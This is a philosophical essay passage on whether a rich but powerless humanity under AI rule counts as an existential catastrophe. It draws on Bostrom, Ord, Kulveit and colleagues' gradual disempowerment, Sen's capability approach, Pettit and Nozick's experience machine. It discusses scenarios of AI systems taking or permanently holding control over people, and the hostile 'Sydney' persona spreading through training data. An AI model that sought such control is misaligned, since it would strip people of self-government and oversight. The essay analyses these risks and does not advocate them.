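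If humanity is rich but powerless, people and civilization still exist, so its situation can count as an existential catastrophe only if it is an unrecoverable dystopia. It is unrecoverable if the loss of control is permanent. To be a dystopia, the world must also have little or no value, and a critic who thinks that comfort, friendship and art have considerable value without self-government will deny that this world meets that condition.

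Ord divides dystopias according to how many of the people living in them want them. As the EA Forum's entry on the subject summarizes it, nobody wants an undesired dystopia, some people want an enforced one, and most people want a desired one. Competition could produce an undesired dystopia if every firm and government did what it had to do to keep up and the result was a world nobody had chosen. On enforced dystopias, McNicoll's (2021) book review *Toby Ord The Precipice* quotes Ord on a world regime that perpetuates itself through "technologically enabled indoctrination, surveillance, and enforcement".

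Of the dystopias in Ord's typology, the desired kind bears most directly on welfare measurement, because it could include Forethought's example of a population designed to endorse its dictator. The typology allows that such a world could still be a catastrophe, so it relies on the objective reading of the case against consumption-based measures.

### How rulers could make their power last

None of these definitions covers a loss of control that people can undo, so it matters whether a regime could last. Economist Bryan Caplan's 2008 essay *The Totalitarian Threat* examines why the totalitarian states of the twentieth century did not last. Nazi Germany lost a war, while the Soviet Union and China became less totalitarian after Stalin and Mao died because their successors were less committed to the system. Richer and freer countries abroad also gave people a reason to doubt what their rulers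 told them.

Caplan argues that technology and politics could remove these weaknesses. Longer lives would postpone the problem of succession, better surveillance and psychological screening would help rulers find disloyal officials, and a world government would have no foreign rivals. He guesses there is a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more. His historical cases were poor as well as oppressive, so they help explain how a regime could last but not how its subjects could be rich.

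*AGI and Lock-in*, a 2022 report by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, describes how artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do any intellectual work that people can, could keep an institution's goals fixed without a long-lived ruler. As in Forethought's scenario, AI systems would enforce a stored set of goals and check one another for drift. The report concludes that such an institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. This conclusion is about what would be feasible, and it assumes that the founders can reliably give an AI the goals they intend.

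The philosopher William MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* describes earlier attempts to entrench values. The Qin dynasty tried to suppress rival schools of thought in China but fell after about fifteen years. The Han dynasty that followed made Confucianism the official doctrine, and it remained influential for about two thousand years. MacAskill thinks AI could make such dominance far more durable. He also thinks even well-meaning people should not want to lock in their present values, which is part of the case for delay.

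MacAskill returned to the subject in *Better Futures*, a 2025 essay series that treats the value of the future as a matter of degree. In one example with illustrative figures, humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving, and a future in which it survives is only 10 per cent as good as the best feasible one. Eliminating the risk of extinction would add a 20 per cent chance of a future worth 10 per cent, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 90 per cent of the value in 80 per cent of cases, a gain of 72 points. The 10 per cent figure reflects a demanding view of how good a future could be. Under this approach, a 30 per cent loss from disempowerment would count as a 30 per cent loss, whether or not it was large enough to be existential.

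### Losing control without a ruler who wants it

In these accounts, somebody deliberately entrenches a regime, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of control that nobody has to plan. They argue that economies, cultures and states have served people reasonably well largely because they needed people to function. AI could remove that dependence even if each firm, consumer and government were only following ordinary incentives.

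In the economy, people matter as both workers and customers. Workers receive around 60 per cent of American GDP, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent. By spending their wages, people decide what others produce, which is why a shop sells the coffee its customers like. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people free to move to others. An AI that matched people at nearly all mental work could take over those other tasks as well.

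Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep people in charge of decisions to lose business to faster rivals. AI systems are easy to copy, and employers do not have to pay them a minimum wage or make social security contributions for them. Workers and firms may stop investing in a skill once they expect machines to acquire it, which makes automation more likely. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues use as an illustration, wages rise for a time and then collapse before automation is complete. If that is right, rising wages would not show that workers were secure.

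Culture has depended on people to spread ideas and customs, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. This set a rough limit on how harmful a culture could become. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the limit will weaken as AI systems write, recommend and eventually consume more cultural material. Their early example is "Sydney", an erratic and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users and journalists published their conversations with it, the text entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now produce similar behaviour in models from other companies. The harm was small and people did much of the spreading, so the case shows only the beginning of the process.

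States have needed citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues cite research that links the spread of schooling and political rights to rulers' need for skilled workers and willing troops. Soldiers and police can also refuse orders, which makes it dangerous to mistreat the population they come from. A government that drew its revenue from AI companies and used machines for policing and administration would have less reason to please its citizens, much like a state funded by oil, and the citizens would have fewer ways to resist.

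### Prosperity without influence

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment in all three areas. Under relative disempowerment, people may live well while their influence shrinks. They compare the cultural case to that of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but whose cultures remain marginal within modern states. In politics, crime might fall and public services might improve. Elections would continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them, and even what the existing law was.

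Under absolute disempowerment, AI systems might outbid people for land and energy, or a state might enforce laws that no human could understand. Most of these outcomes would reduce consumption or shorten lives, but Kulveit and colleagues imagine one that might do neither. In it, people live like cattle on an industrial farm, fed and sheltered by systems they can neither understand nor influence. These people could score well on a consumption-based measure.

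Taxing AI profits to pay everybody a generous income, the usual remedy for lost wages, shows how the three areas interact. In the growth models this would be a clear gain, because it protects consumption. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that citizens would depend on a state that no longer depended on their work. Their material security would rest entirely on political institutions that had lost one of their main reasons to serve them.

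Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, suggests why people might be unable to reverse their disempowerment. Governments that react to one visible crisis after another would lose the experts they need to challenge AI decisions, while the AI kept applying values from an earlier period. In Sahoo's simulation, which is illustrative and not a forecast, the loss becomes irreversible after 15 to 20 years, or after 25 to 35 years if people have formal procedures for contesting decisions.

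Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons for calling permanent disempowerment an existential catastrophe. The first is that people without influence might eventually be unable to feed or protect themselves, which could lead to extinction. The second applies even if their quality of life never falls below today's level. Humanity would have lost the ability to direct resources towards ends it chooses, which they call an enormous loss of potential. By that standard, the permanent disempowerment of a rich humanity is an existential catastrophe without any further judgement about the value of its life. They apply this standard inconsistently, however, since they also write that relative disempowerment in culture is "not obviously bad in and of itself".

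### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios lack a convincing account of how societies respond to technology. He writes that feedback in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario only reinforces the loss of influence. But English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. Opponents of AI have already gone on hunger strike and tried to corrupt training data, and writers have used strikes and collective bargaining to demand rules on its use. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organize than the textile workers were.

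Jedlička also expects countries to take different paths. The European Union has strong labour protections, the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control over companies and public debate, and the United States regulates AI more lightly. A worldwide and permanent loss of human influence would have to happen despite all of these differences.

Kulveit and colleagues give a partial answer. They predict that firms and states that resist automation will lose ground to those that do not, and that automated surveillance could stop protests before they become effective. The machine-breakers are also a weak precedent for Jedlička, who grants that their direct impact was often short-lived. British workers won the vote and better conditions over the following century, but factories and armies still needed them then, and AI might remove that source of power.

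Jedlička's argument is stronger on timing. Job losses would become visible long before machines could do everything, so people could organize while employers and governments still depended on them. But he accepts that events might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before any revolt, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order, perhaps permanently. His critique makes a smooth and unopposed decline seem less likely, but it does not show that people would win or how bad the outcome would be if they lost.

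### Whose potential?

The other main objection is to the definitions themselves. In their 2021 paper *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue that the field bases its central concepts on a "techno-utopian approach" that few people share. This approach combines the hope of transcending human biology, a utilitarianism that seeks the largest total welfare, and a strong priority for the far future. Someone who rejects these ideas may not see what the field calls lost potential as a loss. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study extinction separately from the question of which futures are good, and they want a wider public to help answer that question.

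Bostrom's 2013 paper concedes that existential risk is partly an evaluative concept, because identifying flawed realization and subsequent ruination requires value judgements. He considers permanent stagnation descriptive, but even that category depends on his choice of technological maturity as the standard. He defends this choice by pointing to the astronomical numbers of long and fulfilling lives that a mature civilization could create. If voters in every generation chose to keep today's technology, the result would be an existential catastrophe only if humanity ought to have wanted those lives.

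He replies that people should take moral uncertainty into account. If we can reasonably judge that an outcome might be terrible, we have a reason to avoid it even if it later proves harmless. This helps the case against comfortable disempowerment, since we don't have to be certain that self-government has intrinsic value. But the argument applies too broadly, because almost any permanent choice looks terrible on some moral view.

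Bostrom also notes that people can care about humanity's future without being utilitarians. He quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who sees that future as a shared project. Adams thinks the shape of human history matters, beyond the quality of life of a population "considered in isolation from how it got that way". Consumption-based scores do not measure how a population reached its condition.

A more direct reply would be that humanity loses its potential when people can no longer choose between futures, whichever one they would have chosen. This definition does not require a theory of the best future, and it fits Cremer and Kemp's demand that the public should decide. It still assumes that collective choice matters, whereas a hedonist would say it matters only if it makes people happier. Under this definition, the voters who refuse new technology have kept their potential, because they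 can change their minds at the next election.

### Handing over control willingly

Suppose people vote, after long and open debate, to give an AI permanent authority because it governs better than any parliament has. They chose to give up control and got what they wanted, so it is not obvious that they have lost anything.

Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, with no special place for the human species. He thinks that permanently ruling out a transformation of human nature might be an existential catastrophe. If conscious machines or greatly altered descendants inherited the world and lived well, humanity in his sense would have fulfilled its potential, even if people like us had no say in it. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with the influence of humans, so they would consider the same future a catastrophe.

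A permanent choice can go wrong even if everyone agrees to it. Bostrom imagines a reliable genie who offers humanity any future it wants. Even if everyone agreed on a wish, they might pick a future that turned out to be dismally flawed. Ord's desired dystopias depend on the same possibility. A permanent choice also affects later generations, who would live under a decision they had not made and could not reverse.

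These replies fail if the handover is reversible. People keep control of an AI that does their work if it steps down whenever they ask. The hard case is an irreversible handover that every later generation sincerely welcomes. For Bostrom and Ord, such a handover is a catastrophe only if the resulting world has little of the value it could have had. If potential means humanity's ability to choose, the handover is a catastrophe even though nobody minds, unless the machines count as part of humanity.

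### Which outcomes count

The table applies the definitions to seven outcomes. "Yes" means the outcome is an existential catastrophe or, in the last column, that the model scores it as one. The last column describes models like Jones's that give survivors their full consumption score. Growiec and Prettner's models also score disempowerment by a misaligned AI as death.

| Outcome | Bostrom, 2002 | Bostrom, 2013 | Ord, 2020 | Kulveit and colleagues, 2025 | Extinction-only model |
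|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All intelligent life on Earth dies out | Yes: bang | Yes: extinction | Yes: extinction | Yes | Yes |
| An AI rules rich people for ever and halts technology | Yes: crunch | Yes: permanent stagnation | Only if little value remains | Yes | No |
| An AI rules rich people for ever, technology matures, and nearly all potential value is lost | Yes: shriek | Yes: flawed realization | Yes: unrecoverable dystopia | Yes | No |
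| An AI rules rich people for ever, technology matures, and most other value is kept | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not | Yes, if lost control is enough | No |
| People govern themselves but never choose to develop mature technology | Probably: crunch | Yes: permanent stagnation | No, while they can change course | No | No |
| A world dictatorship falls after two centuries | No | No | No | No | No |
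| Flourishing, conscious machines replace humans, who die out | No | No | Probably not | Yes | Yes |

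## Sen's critique of welfarism and the capability approach

Amartya Sen rejects welfarism, arguing that utilities alone, however well economists measure them, don't provide enough information to judge a society. In his alternative, the capability approach, he assesses society by what people are able to do and be. His argument doesn't depend on humanity's long-term potential, so it also applies to losses of control that Bostrom and Ord would not call catastrophes, such as those that later generations could undo.

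### The information that welfarists ignore

In their edited volume *Utilitarianism and beyond*, Sen and the philosopher Bernard Williams (1982) treat a moral principle as a rule about which information to ignore. A welfarist comparing two societies needs only one number for each person, that person's utility. A utilitarian then adds up the numbers, ignoring whose they are. Sen and Williams compare the people in this calculation to petrol tanks in a study of a nation's fuel consumption.

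The growth models ignore even more, because they replace each person's utility with a function of consumption. An economist could correct that by measuring utility better, but Sen's objection would remain, since it concerns utility itself. Sen doesn't have to reject the rest of the economist's method. *Utilitarianism and Welfarism* (Sen 1979) criticizes utilitarianism without disputing that people should judge actions by their consequences.

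In *Equality of What?*, Sen (1979) tests several rules of distribution on a disabled man who gets half as much utility as his neighbour from any given income. Suppose, for illustration, that utility rises with the square root of income and that the two men have 100 units to share. A utilitarian gives the disabled man 20 and his neighbour 80, because the neighbour turns income into utility more efficiently. A planner who wants both men to have the same utility gives the disabled man 80 and his neighbour 20. The philosopher John Rawls proposed comparing people by their "primary goods", such as rights, liberties, opportunities and income. A planner who followed him would split the income equally.

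Sen then supposes that the disabled man is cheerful, perhaps because he is religious or expects little from life, and so is exactly as happy as his neighbour when they have equal incomes.

| What the planner compares | Disabled man's share if he is unhappy | His share if he is cheerful |
|---|---|---|
| Utility from an extra unit of income | 20 | 20 |
| Total utility | 80 | 50 |
| Primary goods | 50 | 50 |

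Once the man is cheerful, none of these planners has a reason to give him more than half. He still can't get around, and Sen thinks this gives him a claim to help, but the planners lack information about what he is able to do. Sen's examples of "basic capabilities" include moving about, meeting one's need for food and shelter, and taking part in the community's social life.

Rawls could object to many losses of control, since his list of primary goods includes basic liberties and he does not let society trade them for economic gain. But Sen argues that Rawls counts goods when he should count what people can do with them. The difference matters if people keep the right to vote but their votes stop affecting anything, as could happen in the political decline that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

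### Functionings, capabilities and unused options

In Sen's terminology, functionings are the things a person does or is, such as being well nourished or taking part in politics. A capability is the real opportunity to achieve a functioning. In *Freedom of Choice*, Sen (1987) points out that two people with identical bicycles differ greatly in their ability to move about if one is disabled. Similarly, someone with a fast metabolism needs more food, and so more income, to be equally well nourished.

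Sen's best-known illustration compares fasting with starving. A person who fasts for religious reasons may eat as little as a person who has no food. They have the same functioning, hunger, but the one who fasts could eat and chooses not to. Measures of consumption and nutrition give both people the same score.

Standard consumer theory leaves out this difference. It values a consumer's budget set, meaning all the bundles of goods she can afford, by the one bundle she picks. As Sen notes, the theory therefore implies that she would be just as well off if every other bundle became unavailable. By that reasoning, an AI that gave people exactly what they would have chosen, and allowed them nothing else, would do them no harm.

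Sen distinguishes a person's freedom from her interests. Losing an option she never takes may not harm her interests, but he calls it a non sequitur to conclude that she has lost no freedom. His argument doesn't require every option to be worth keeping. Few people would miss the twentieth brand of toothpaste, which is one reason economists disagree about how to measure freedom of choice.

Earlier economists would have found Sen's concern less strange. Sen cites John Hicks, who wrote that classical economists in the tradition of Adam Smith treated efficiency as only a secondary argument for economic freedom. Hicks gave up welfarism in the late 1950s, as Kotaro Suzumura recounts in *Pigou's "Old" Welfare Economics, Hicks's Farewell to Welfarism*.

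Capabilities are hard to observe, so Sen often relies on functionings instead. In 1984, South Africa had a gross national product of $2,340 per head and a life expectancy of 54 years. China's figures were $310 and 69 years. Sen treats long lives as evidence of the freedom to live long, reasonably assuming that nearly everyone who can live longer does. Jones and Klenow's index also counts life expectancy, as does the United Nations' Human Development Index, which drew on Sen's work. But a comparison of income and longevity leaves out that most South Africans could not vote in 1984 and that China had one-party rule.

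### Well-being and agency

In *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, his 1984 Dewey Lectures, Sen distinguishes a person's well-being from her agency and argues that neither can be reduced to the other. Well-being concerns how her own life goes. Agency concerns the goals she pursues, which may have nothing to do with her comfort. A dissident who goes to prison for printing a banned newspaper sacrifices well-being to advance her goals. Sen also distinguishes what people achieve from what they are free to achieve, which gives four things to assess: well-being achievement, well-being freedom, agency achievement and agency freedom.

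| Aspect of a person's life | Meaning | Under comfortable disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being achievement | How well her own life goes | High, apart from any harm that powerlessness itself does |
| Well-being freedom | Her opportunities to live well | Possibly wide in private life |
| Agency achievement | How far her goals come about | High if whoever is in charge acts on her goals |
| Agency freedom | Her power to advance the goals she chooses | Low for any goal that concerns how society runs |

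Consumption-based measures capture only part of well-being achievement. A better measure of preference satisfaction might also capture agency achievement, since it would count whether a person's goals for her country are met. But in his 1992 book *Inequality Reexamined*, Sen distinguishes a person's goals being met from her helping to meet them. If a machine ends poverty, someone who wanted poverty to end gets her wish, though she played no part. If machines did everything, all of people's goals might be met without any help from them.

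Sen's 2005 article *Human Rights and Capabilities* distinguishes people's opportunities from the process by which things happen to them. Sen imagines a young woman, Natasha, who wants to go out for the evening. If the authorities make her stay at home, she loses an opportunity. If they order her to go out, she does what she had planned, but they have still violated her freedom. Sen concludes that capabilities do not cover every kind of freedom, because they concern opportunities. A government could therefore give its people every capability on a list and still wrong them by how it makes decisions.

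How much agency freedom people lose depends on which decisions they no longer control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control at a lower level while keeping it at higher ones. For example, residents who let an AI run their city's traffic lights have lost little if they can replace the AI. The paper also argues that AI far below superintelligence could cause individuals and groups to lose some control.

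*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) reports the view, held by some AI safety researchers, that loss of control is itself a harm, alongside financial loss and loss of life. Sen's account of agency offers a reason for that view, because a person who can no longer advance her goals has lost something even if her money and life are safe.

### Adaptive preferences

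People's wants can depend on their options, which is a problem for economists who would avoid listing capabilities by asking people how satisfied they are or observing what they choose. In *Sour Grapes*, a chapter of Sen and Williams's book, the social theorist Jon Elster discusses the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. A utilitarian would say that the fox loses nothing when someone keeps him from the grapes, since he no longer wants them. Elster calls preferences like the fox's adaptive. They shrink to fit what is available, without the person intending or noticing it.

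Elster distinguishes adaptation from learning and from deliberate efforts to want less, such as those of Stoics and Buddhists. If a farm worker moves to a city and comes to prefer it because he has learned what city life is like, returning to the farm will not by itself restore his old preference. If his preference changes back whenever he moves back, he is only getting used to wherever he is, and his preferences give little guidance about where he would be better off. Elster admits that reversibility is an imperfect test, because addiction, like learning, can be irreversible.

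Better opportunities can make people less satisfied. Elster cites a study of American soldiers that found more frustration about promotion in the services where promotion was more common. Good prospects may have raised hopes too high, or, as Elster suggests, soldiers who had a real chance of promotion may have stopped talking themselves out of wanting it. A population with no prospect of political influence might likewise complain less than one with a small prospect of it.

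In his 1985 book *Commodities and Capabilities*, Sen discusses a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Nearly half of the widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, compared with about 2.5 per cent of the widows, although widows were an especially deprived group. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who showed no anger about their lack of clean water until a government programme taught them to expect better.

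These examples cast doubt on any measure based on reported satisfaction or choice, including surveys of what people would pay for political voice. People who have gone decades without influence may say they would pay little for it because they have stopped hoping for it. The examples do not show, however, that every contented person has adapted.

Forethought imagines a dictator whose population someone has designed to endorse him, which is a case of manipulation. Elster doubts that rulers can deliberately produce contentment. He follows the historian Paul Veyne in thinking that subjects come to accept their lot because constant frustration would be unbearable, which happens to suit their rulers. But Elster was writing in 1982 about human rulers, whose methods were much cruder than those of an AI that could shape everything a child heard and read.

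Sen and Williams also argue that something can be valuable even if nobody wants it, since a person under a severely oppressive regime may not have the courage to want freedom. They consider a compromise in which freedom matters only if somebody wants it, but how much it matters does not depend on how strongly anyone wants it. Oddly, freedom could then matter a great deal while only one person faintly wanted it, and not at all once that person stopped wanting it.

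### When rights conflict with preferences

A planner who satisfies preferences may have to override people's decisions about their own lives. Most economists accept the Pareto principle, which holds that one outcome is better than another if everybody prefers it. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, proved that this principle can conflict with letting even two people each decide one personal matter.

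In Sen's example, society has to rank three outcomes for a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes: a prudish man reads it, his less prudish neighbour reads it, or nobody does. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let his neighbour enjoy it. The neighbour would most like the prude to read it, would next prefer to read it himself, and least wants it to go unread, which he considers a waste.

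- The prude has the right to decide whether he reads the book when the alternative is that nobody does. He prefers not to, so "nobody reads" ranks above "the prude reads".
- The neighbour has the same right over his own reading. He wants to read it, so "the neighbour reads" ranks above "nobody reads".
- Both men would rather the prude read it than the neighbour, so by the Pareto principle "the prude reads" ranks above "the neighbour reads".

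The ranking is circular, so whichever outcome society picks, another ranks above it. If each man decides for himself, the neighbour reads the book and the prude doesn't. A planner who follows the Pareto principle must reject that result, because both men would prefer that the prude read it instead.

Some economists keep the principle by discounting preferences about other people's business. As Sen and Williams report, James Mirrlees proposes ignoring some of the unhappiness that people could decide not to feel, and Peter Hammond revises preferences to take account of rights. Sen and Williams question whether the result is still utilitarianism, since Hammond says that his revised "utility" may have little to do with what people prefer. Robert Nozick, a libertarian philosopher, instead took rights out of the ranking. In his view, each man has the right to decide what he reads, and society ranks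 only the outcomes that are still possible after those decisions.

The two men could also agree that the prude will read the book and the neighbour will not. Both would prefer that outcome, but they could make this deal only because each had a right he could give up.

The benevolent AI in Growiec and Prettner's cornucopia scenario would sometimes have to choose between giving people what they all preferred and letting them run their own lives, even if it knew everybody's preferences and had no selfish aims. But Sen's theorem about this conflict concerns private decisions, so it does not establish that people should also control public ones.

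### The kindly master

The philosopher Philip Pettit's argument in *Republicanism* (1997) applies more directly to public power. He considers a slave whose master is kind and never interferes. The slave may do as he likes, but only while the master's goodwill lasts, so he has reason to flatter the master and watch his moods. Pettit calls the slave unfree because the master could interfere at any time. He defines freedom as non-domination, meaning that nobody has the power to interfere in a person's choices at will.

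Counting options would miss part of what Pettit's account covers, because the slave may have as many options as a free man. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), Sen considers a disabled woman who cannot leave her house without help. She might have no help, reliable volunteers, or paid servants who have to obey her. Either kind of help gives her much more capability than none. Pettit's theory also gives her a reason to prefer the servants, since the volunteers could stop coming. Sen accepts that both differences matter and does not try to reduce one to the other.

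In *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?*, Christian List argues that freedom as non-domination has a similar formal structure to Sen's individual rights, and shows that it therefore conflicts with the Pareto principle in much the same way. A planner who guaranteed everybody non-domination would sometimes have to accept an outcome that everybody liked less than another available one.

Sen's view of freedom is in one respect more favorable to a benevolent ruler than Pettit's. He thinks people can become freer through decisions they do not make themselves. When a government eradicates malaria, for example, people become free to live without it, as they would have chosen. An AI that always acted on people's wishes might seem to make them freer in the same way. In *Freedom in the Spirit of Sen*, Pettit develops Sen's view by distinguishing active from virtual control. People have active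 control when they make a decision themselves, and virtual control when they leave it to someone else but would step in if they disliked the result. Citizens who could overrule an AI government would have virtual control even if they never did so.

People can lose virtual control without anyone taking it from them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a "passive" loss of control, in which people rely so heavily on AI for decisions and other important functions that they undermine their own control. They might keep the legal power to step in but no longer understand enough to know when they should.

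Critics of Pettit, including the philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, argue that freedom depends on how likely interference is. If a master will almost certainly leave his slave alone, they think his mere power to interfere reduces the slave's freedom only a little. An AI with permanently benevolent goals would be an extreme case, because it would have enormous power but would almost certainly never abuse it.

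Pettit's 1997 definition leaves some room for this reply. He does not count interference as domination if something forces the powerful party to follow the interests and ideas of the people affected, and a perfectly aligned AI might meet that condition. In his 2012 book *On the People's Terms*, he requires that the people themselves control the power. By that standard, the AI would dominate them however kind it was. But Pettit's argument fits an AI ruler better than a gradual loss of influence through competition, because domination requires a dominator and in the gradual case nobody may be in charge.

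### Which capabilities, and who decides

Nussbaum's version of the capability approach lists ten central capabilities, including life, bodily health, practical reason and control over one's political and material environment. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025), which applies her version to AI, reads her as holding that nobody can remove a central capability from the list without violating human dignity. On this reading, a population with no political control falls short however rich it is, while people who could vote but choose not to don't fall short on that account. *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025) likewise follows Nussbaum in treating capabilities as freedoms that each person may or may not use.

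Sen refuses to fix a list of capabilities, because he thinks the right list depends on its purpose and on public discussion. Political participation still belongs on the list, because people need free speech and some influence to hold that discussion. In *Development as Freedom*, Sen (2000) argues that political freedom is good in itself, helps get governments to respond, and helps people work out what they need and value. On Sen's account, a society that has lost its political voice therefore has no legitimate way to settle the rest of its list.

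Weighing capabilities against one another is harder. In *Equality of What?*, Sen says that the weights will depend partly on a society's culture and conventions, and he expects people's agreement to produce only a partial ranking. In the earlier comparison based on Jones's model, for example, with γ = 2, the free world reaches 86 per cent of the upper limit of utility and the much richer powerless world reaches 99.7 per cent. If political voice scores 1 in the free world and 0 in the powerless one, the free world ranks first as long as voice carries more than about 12 per cent of the total weight. People whose preferred weights range from 15 to 40 per cent can therefore agree on the ranking. If some of them prefer 5 per cent, there is no agreed ranking.

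Nussbaum avoids such weights by insisting on every central capability, but this makes her theory rigid. People in a very poor country might reasonably accept less political voice for a time in return for clean water, and a theory in which both losses are equally wrong gives them little help in choosing.

Critics also object that calling someone's preferences adaptive is paternalistic. The philosopher Serene Khader, in her 2011 book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, argues that outsiders often mistake a sensible bargain for impaired autonomy. A woman who eats last to keep the peace at home may know exactly what she is giving up and have no better option. Khader reserves the term for preferences that harm a person's basic flourishing, formed in bad conditions, and would probably change if the person reflected on them in better conditions. She wants development workers to talk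 with the people concerned to find out whether their preferences fit this definition.

Under Khader's approach, it would be hard to dismiss people's preference for handing decisions to an AI as adaptive if they had governed themselves and understood what they were giving up. Their grandchildren, however, would never have governed themselves. Finding out whether the grandchildren's contentment was adaptive would require letting them try self-government and seeing whether they wanted to keep it, which a permanent handover rules out.

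## The experience machine and objective-list theories

Suppose the grandchildren's contentment were genuine and their lives felt as good as any life could. Whether they had still lost something depends partly on whether welfare depends only on how life feels.

### Nozick's argument

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagines a device that can give people any experience they want. A woman could seem to write a great novel or make a friend while she floated in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. She would choose her experiences from a large library, and once inside she would not know that she was there. Other people could plug in too, so nobody would need her to stay outside. He expects most readers to refuse. His argument runs roughly as follows:

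1. If only experience affects how well a person's life goes, a life in the machine is better for her than an ordinary one, because its experiences are better.
2. Most reasonable people would refuse to plug in for life, even if they trusted the machine and ignored their duties to others.
3. The best explanation is that something besides experience matters to them for its own sake.
4. The best explanation of that, in turn, is that something besides experience is good for people.
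5. Welfare therefore does not consist only of experience.

Weijers and Nicholls (2018) also give a shorter version of the argument in *Freebie Problem*: if hedonism were true, nearly all reasonable people would connect to the experience machine, but they would not, so hedonism is false. This version fails if people can be wrong about what is good for them. The longer version allows for such mistakes, but a rival explanation of why people refuse to connect would undermine it.

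The experience machine is an objection to any theory on which welfare depends only on how life feels from the inside, the best known of which is hedonism. It does not directly test consumption-based measures, which track consumption rather than feelings. The score of a woman in the machine would depend on the price statisticians put on its services. If they recorded only her electricity and liquid food, she would score close to subsistence, and staying out would score higher for a reason unrelated to the value of contact with reality. But if the objection succeeds, an economist can't defend leaving human control out of the measure by pointing out that people would feel no worse without it.

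### A country run for its people

To test the measure, a case has to hold consumption, survival and experience equal and vary only control. Imagine a country in which an AI writes the laws, sets the taxes, plans the cities and decides on war and trade. It also chooses each person's career and home, and chooses well. The inhabitants are rich and healthy. They have real friends, climb real mountains, read accurate news and know exactly how their country works. They pick their own meals and hobbies but make no important decisions.

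Nozick described a similar case, the "result machine", which would produce in the world any result its user would have produced and would add the user's share to any joint effort. Its results would be real, but he still found such machines disturbing because of "their living of our lives for us". Growiec and Prettner's cornucopia resembles a result machine for a whole society.

Only some of the reasons for refusing the tank apply to the managed country.

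| What a person might mind losing | In the tank | In the managed country |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with reality | Lost | Kept |
| The company of real people | Lost | Kept |
| Being a certain sort of person, such as brave or kind | Lost, in Nozick's view | Mostly kept |
| Doing things, as well as having the experience of doing them | Lost | Kept in leisure, lost in work and politics |
| Choosing freely | Lost | Lost for every important decision |

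The first two losses probably explain much of the horror people feel at the tank, and neither occurs in the managed country. Only the wish to act and choose carries over. In his 1989 discussion of the machine, Nozick says people want particular kinds of contact with reality, including altering it and creating something new. The country's inhabitants have some of this contact, since they can paint and garden, but they cannot alter their society.

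The intuition also weakens if the AI gives private decisions back to people. Most people would presumably object to a machine choosing their career, however well it chose. If they picked their own careers and homes and the AI only governed, the contrast with life today would be smaller, because a single voter among a hundred million already decides almost nothing. Citizens would lose power as a group, whereas Nozick's cases each concern one person.

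### Experiments on the machine

Many philosophers have treated the second premise as obvious. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020 show that 77 per cent of 1,642 philosophers would stay out of the machine and 13 per cent would enter. Experiments with other people and other versions of the case have found much less agreement.

In 2010 Felipe De Brigard reversed the choice. He asked students to imagine learning that their whole lives had been a simulation and that they could now unplug. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that 54 per cent chose reality when they knew nothing about their real lives. That fell to 13 per cent if they were really in a maximum-security prison, and to 50 per cent if they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. He attributed the results to status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard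 still defends this explanation and adds risk aversion.

Each of these groups contained 24 students, so the gap between 54 and 50 per cent is one student. The Monaco result is also awkward for hedonists, because half the group turned down a life that was real and presumably more pleasant. The philosopher Basil Smith offered another explanation in 2011, which is that people who unplug lose their friends and home, and it is reasonable to want to keep those.

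*Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers 2013) reports that 66 of 79 first-year students (84 per cent) preferred reality when given the original case. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of those who refused the machine gave reasons that the case rules out, such as a fear that it would malfunction. To reduce status quo bias, Weijers asked 77 other students to advise a stranger who had already spent half his life in a machine and had nearly all his best experiences there, and 55 per cent recommended the machine.

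Boris would have a far more enjoyable life in the machine, so people who advise him to enter it might still value reality but value the extra pleasure more. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, therefore made the two lives equally happy. Of 81 people, 73 told Boris to choose reality. Rowland did not offer the answer that the lives were equally good, though only one of the 73 said they would have chosen it. A more serious problem is that Boris gives up no happiness by choosing reality in this version. Anybody with the slightest doubt about hedonism should choose reality, so the result does not show how much people value it.

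In 2018 Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with a pill that makes life feel much better but leaves a person's perception of the world intact. Acceptance rose from 29 per cent for the machine to 53 per cent for the pill. An objection in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that the pill raises a different question, whether feelings should fit circumstances. But the pill result is more useful for the managed country, because its inhabitants, like people who take the pill, stay in touch with the world.

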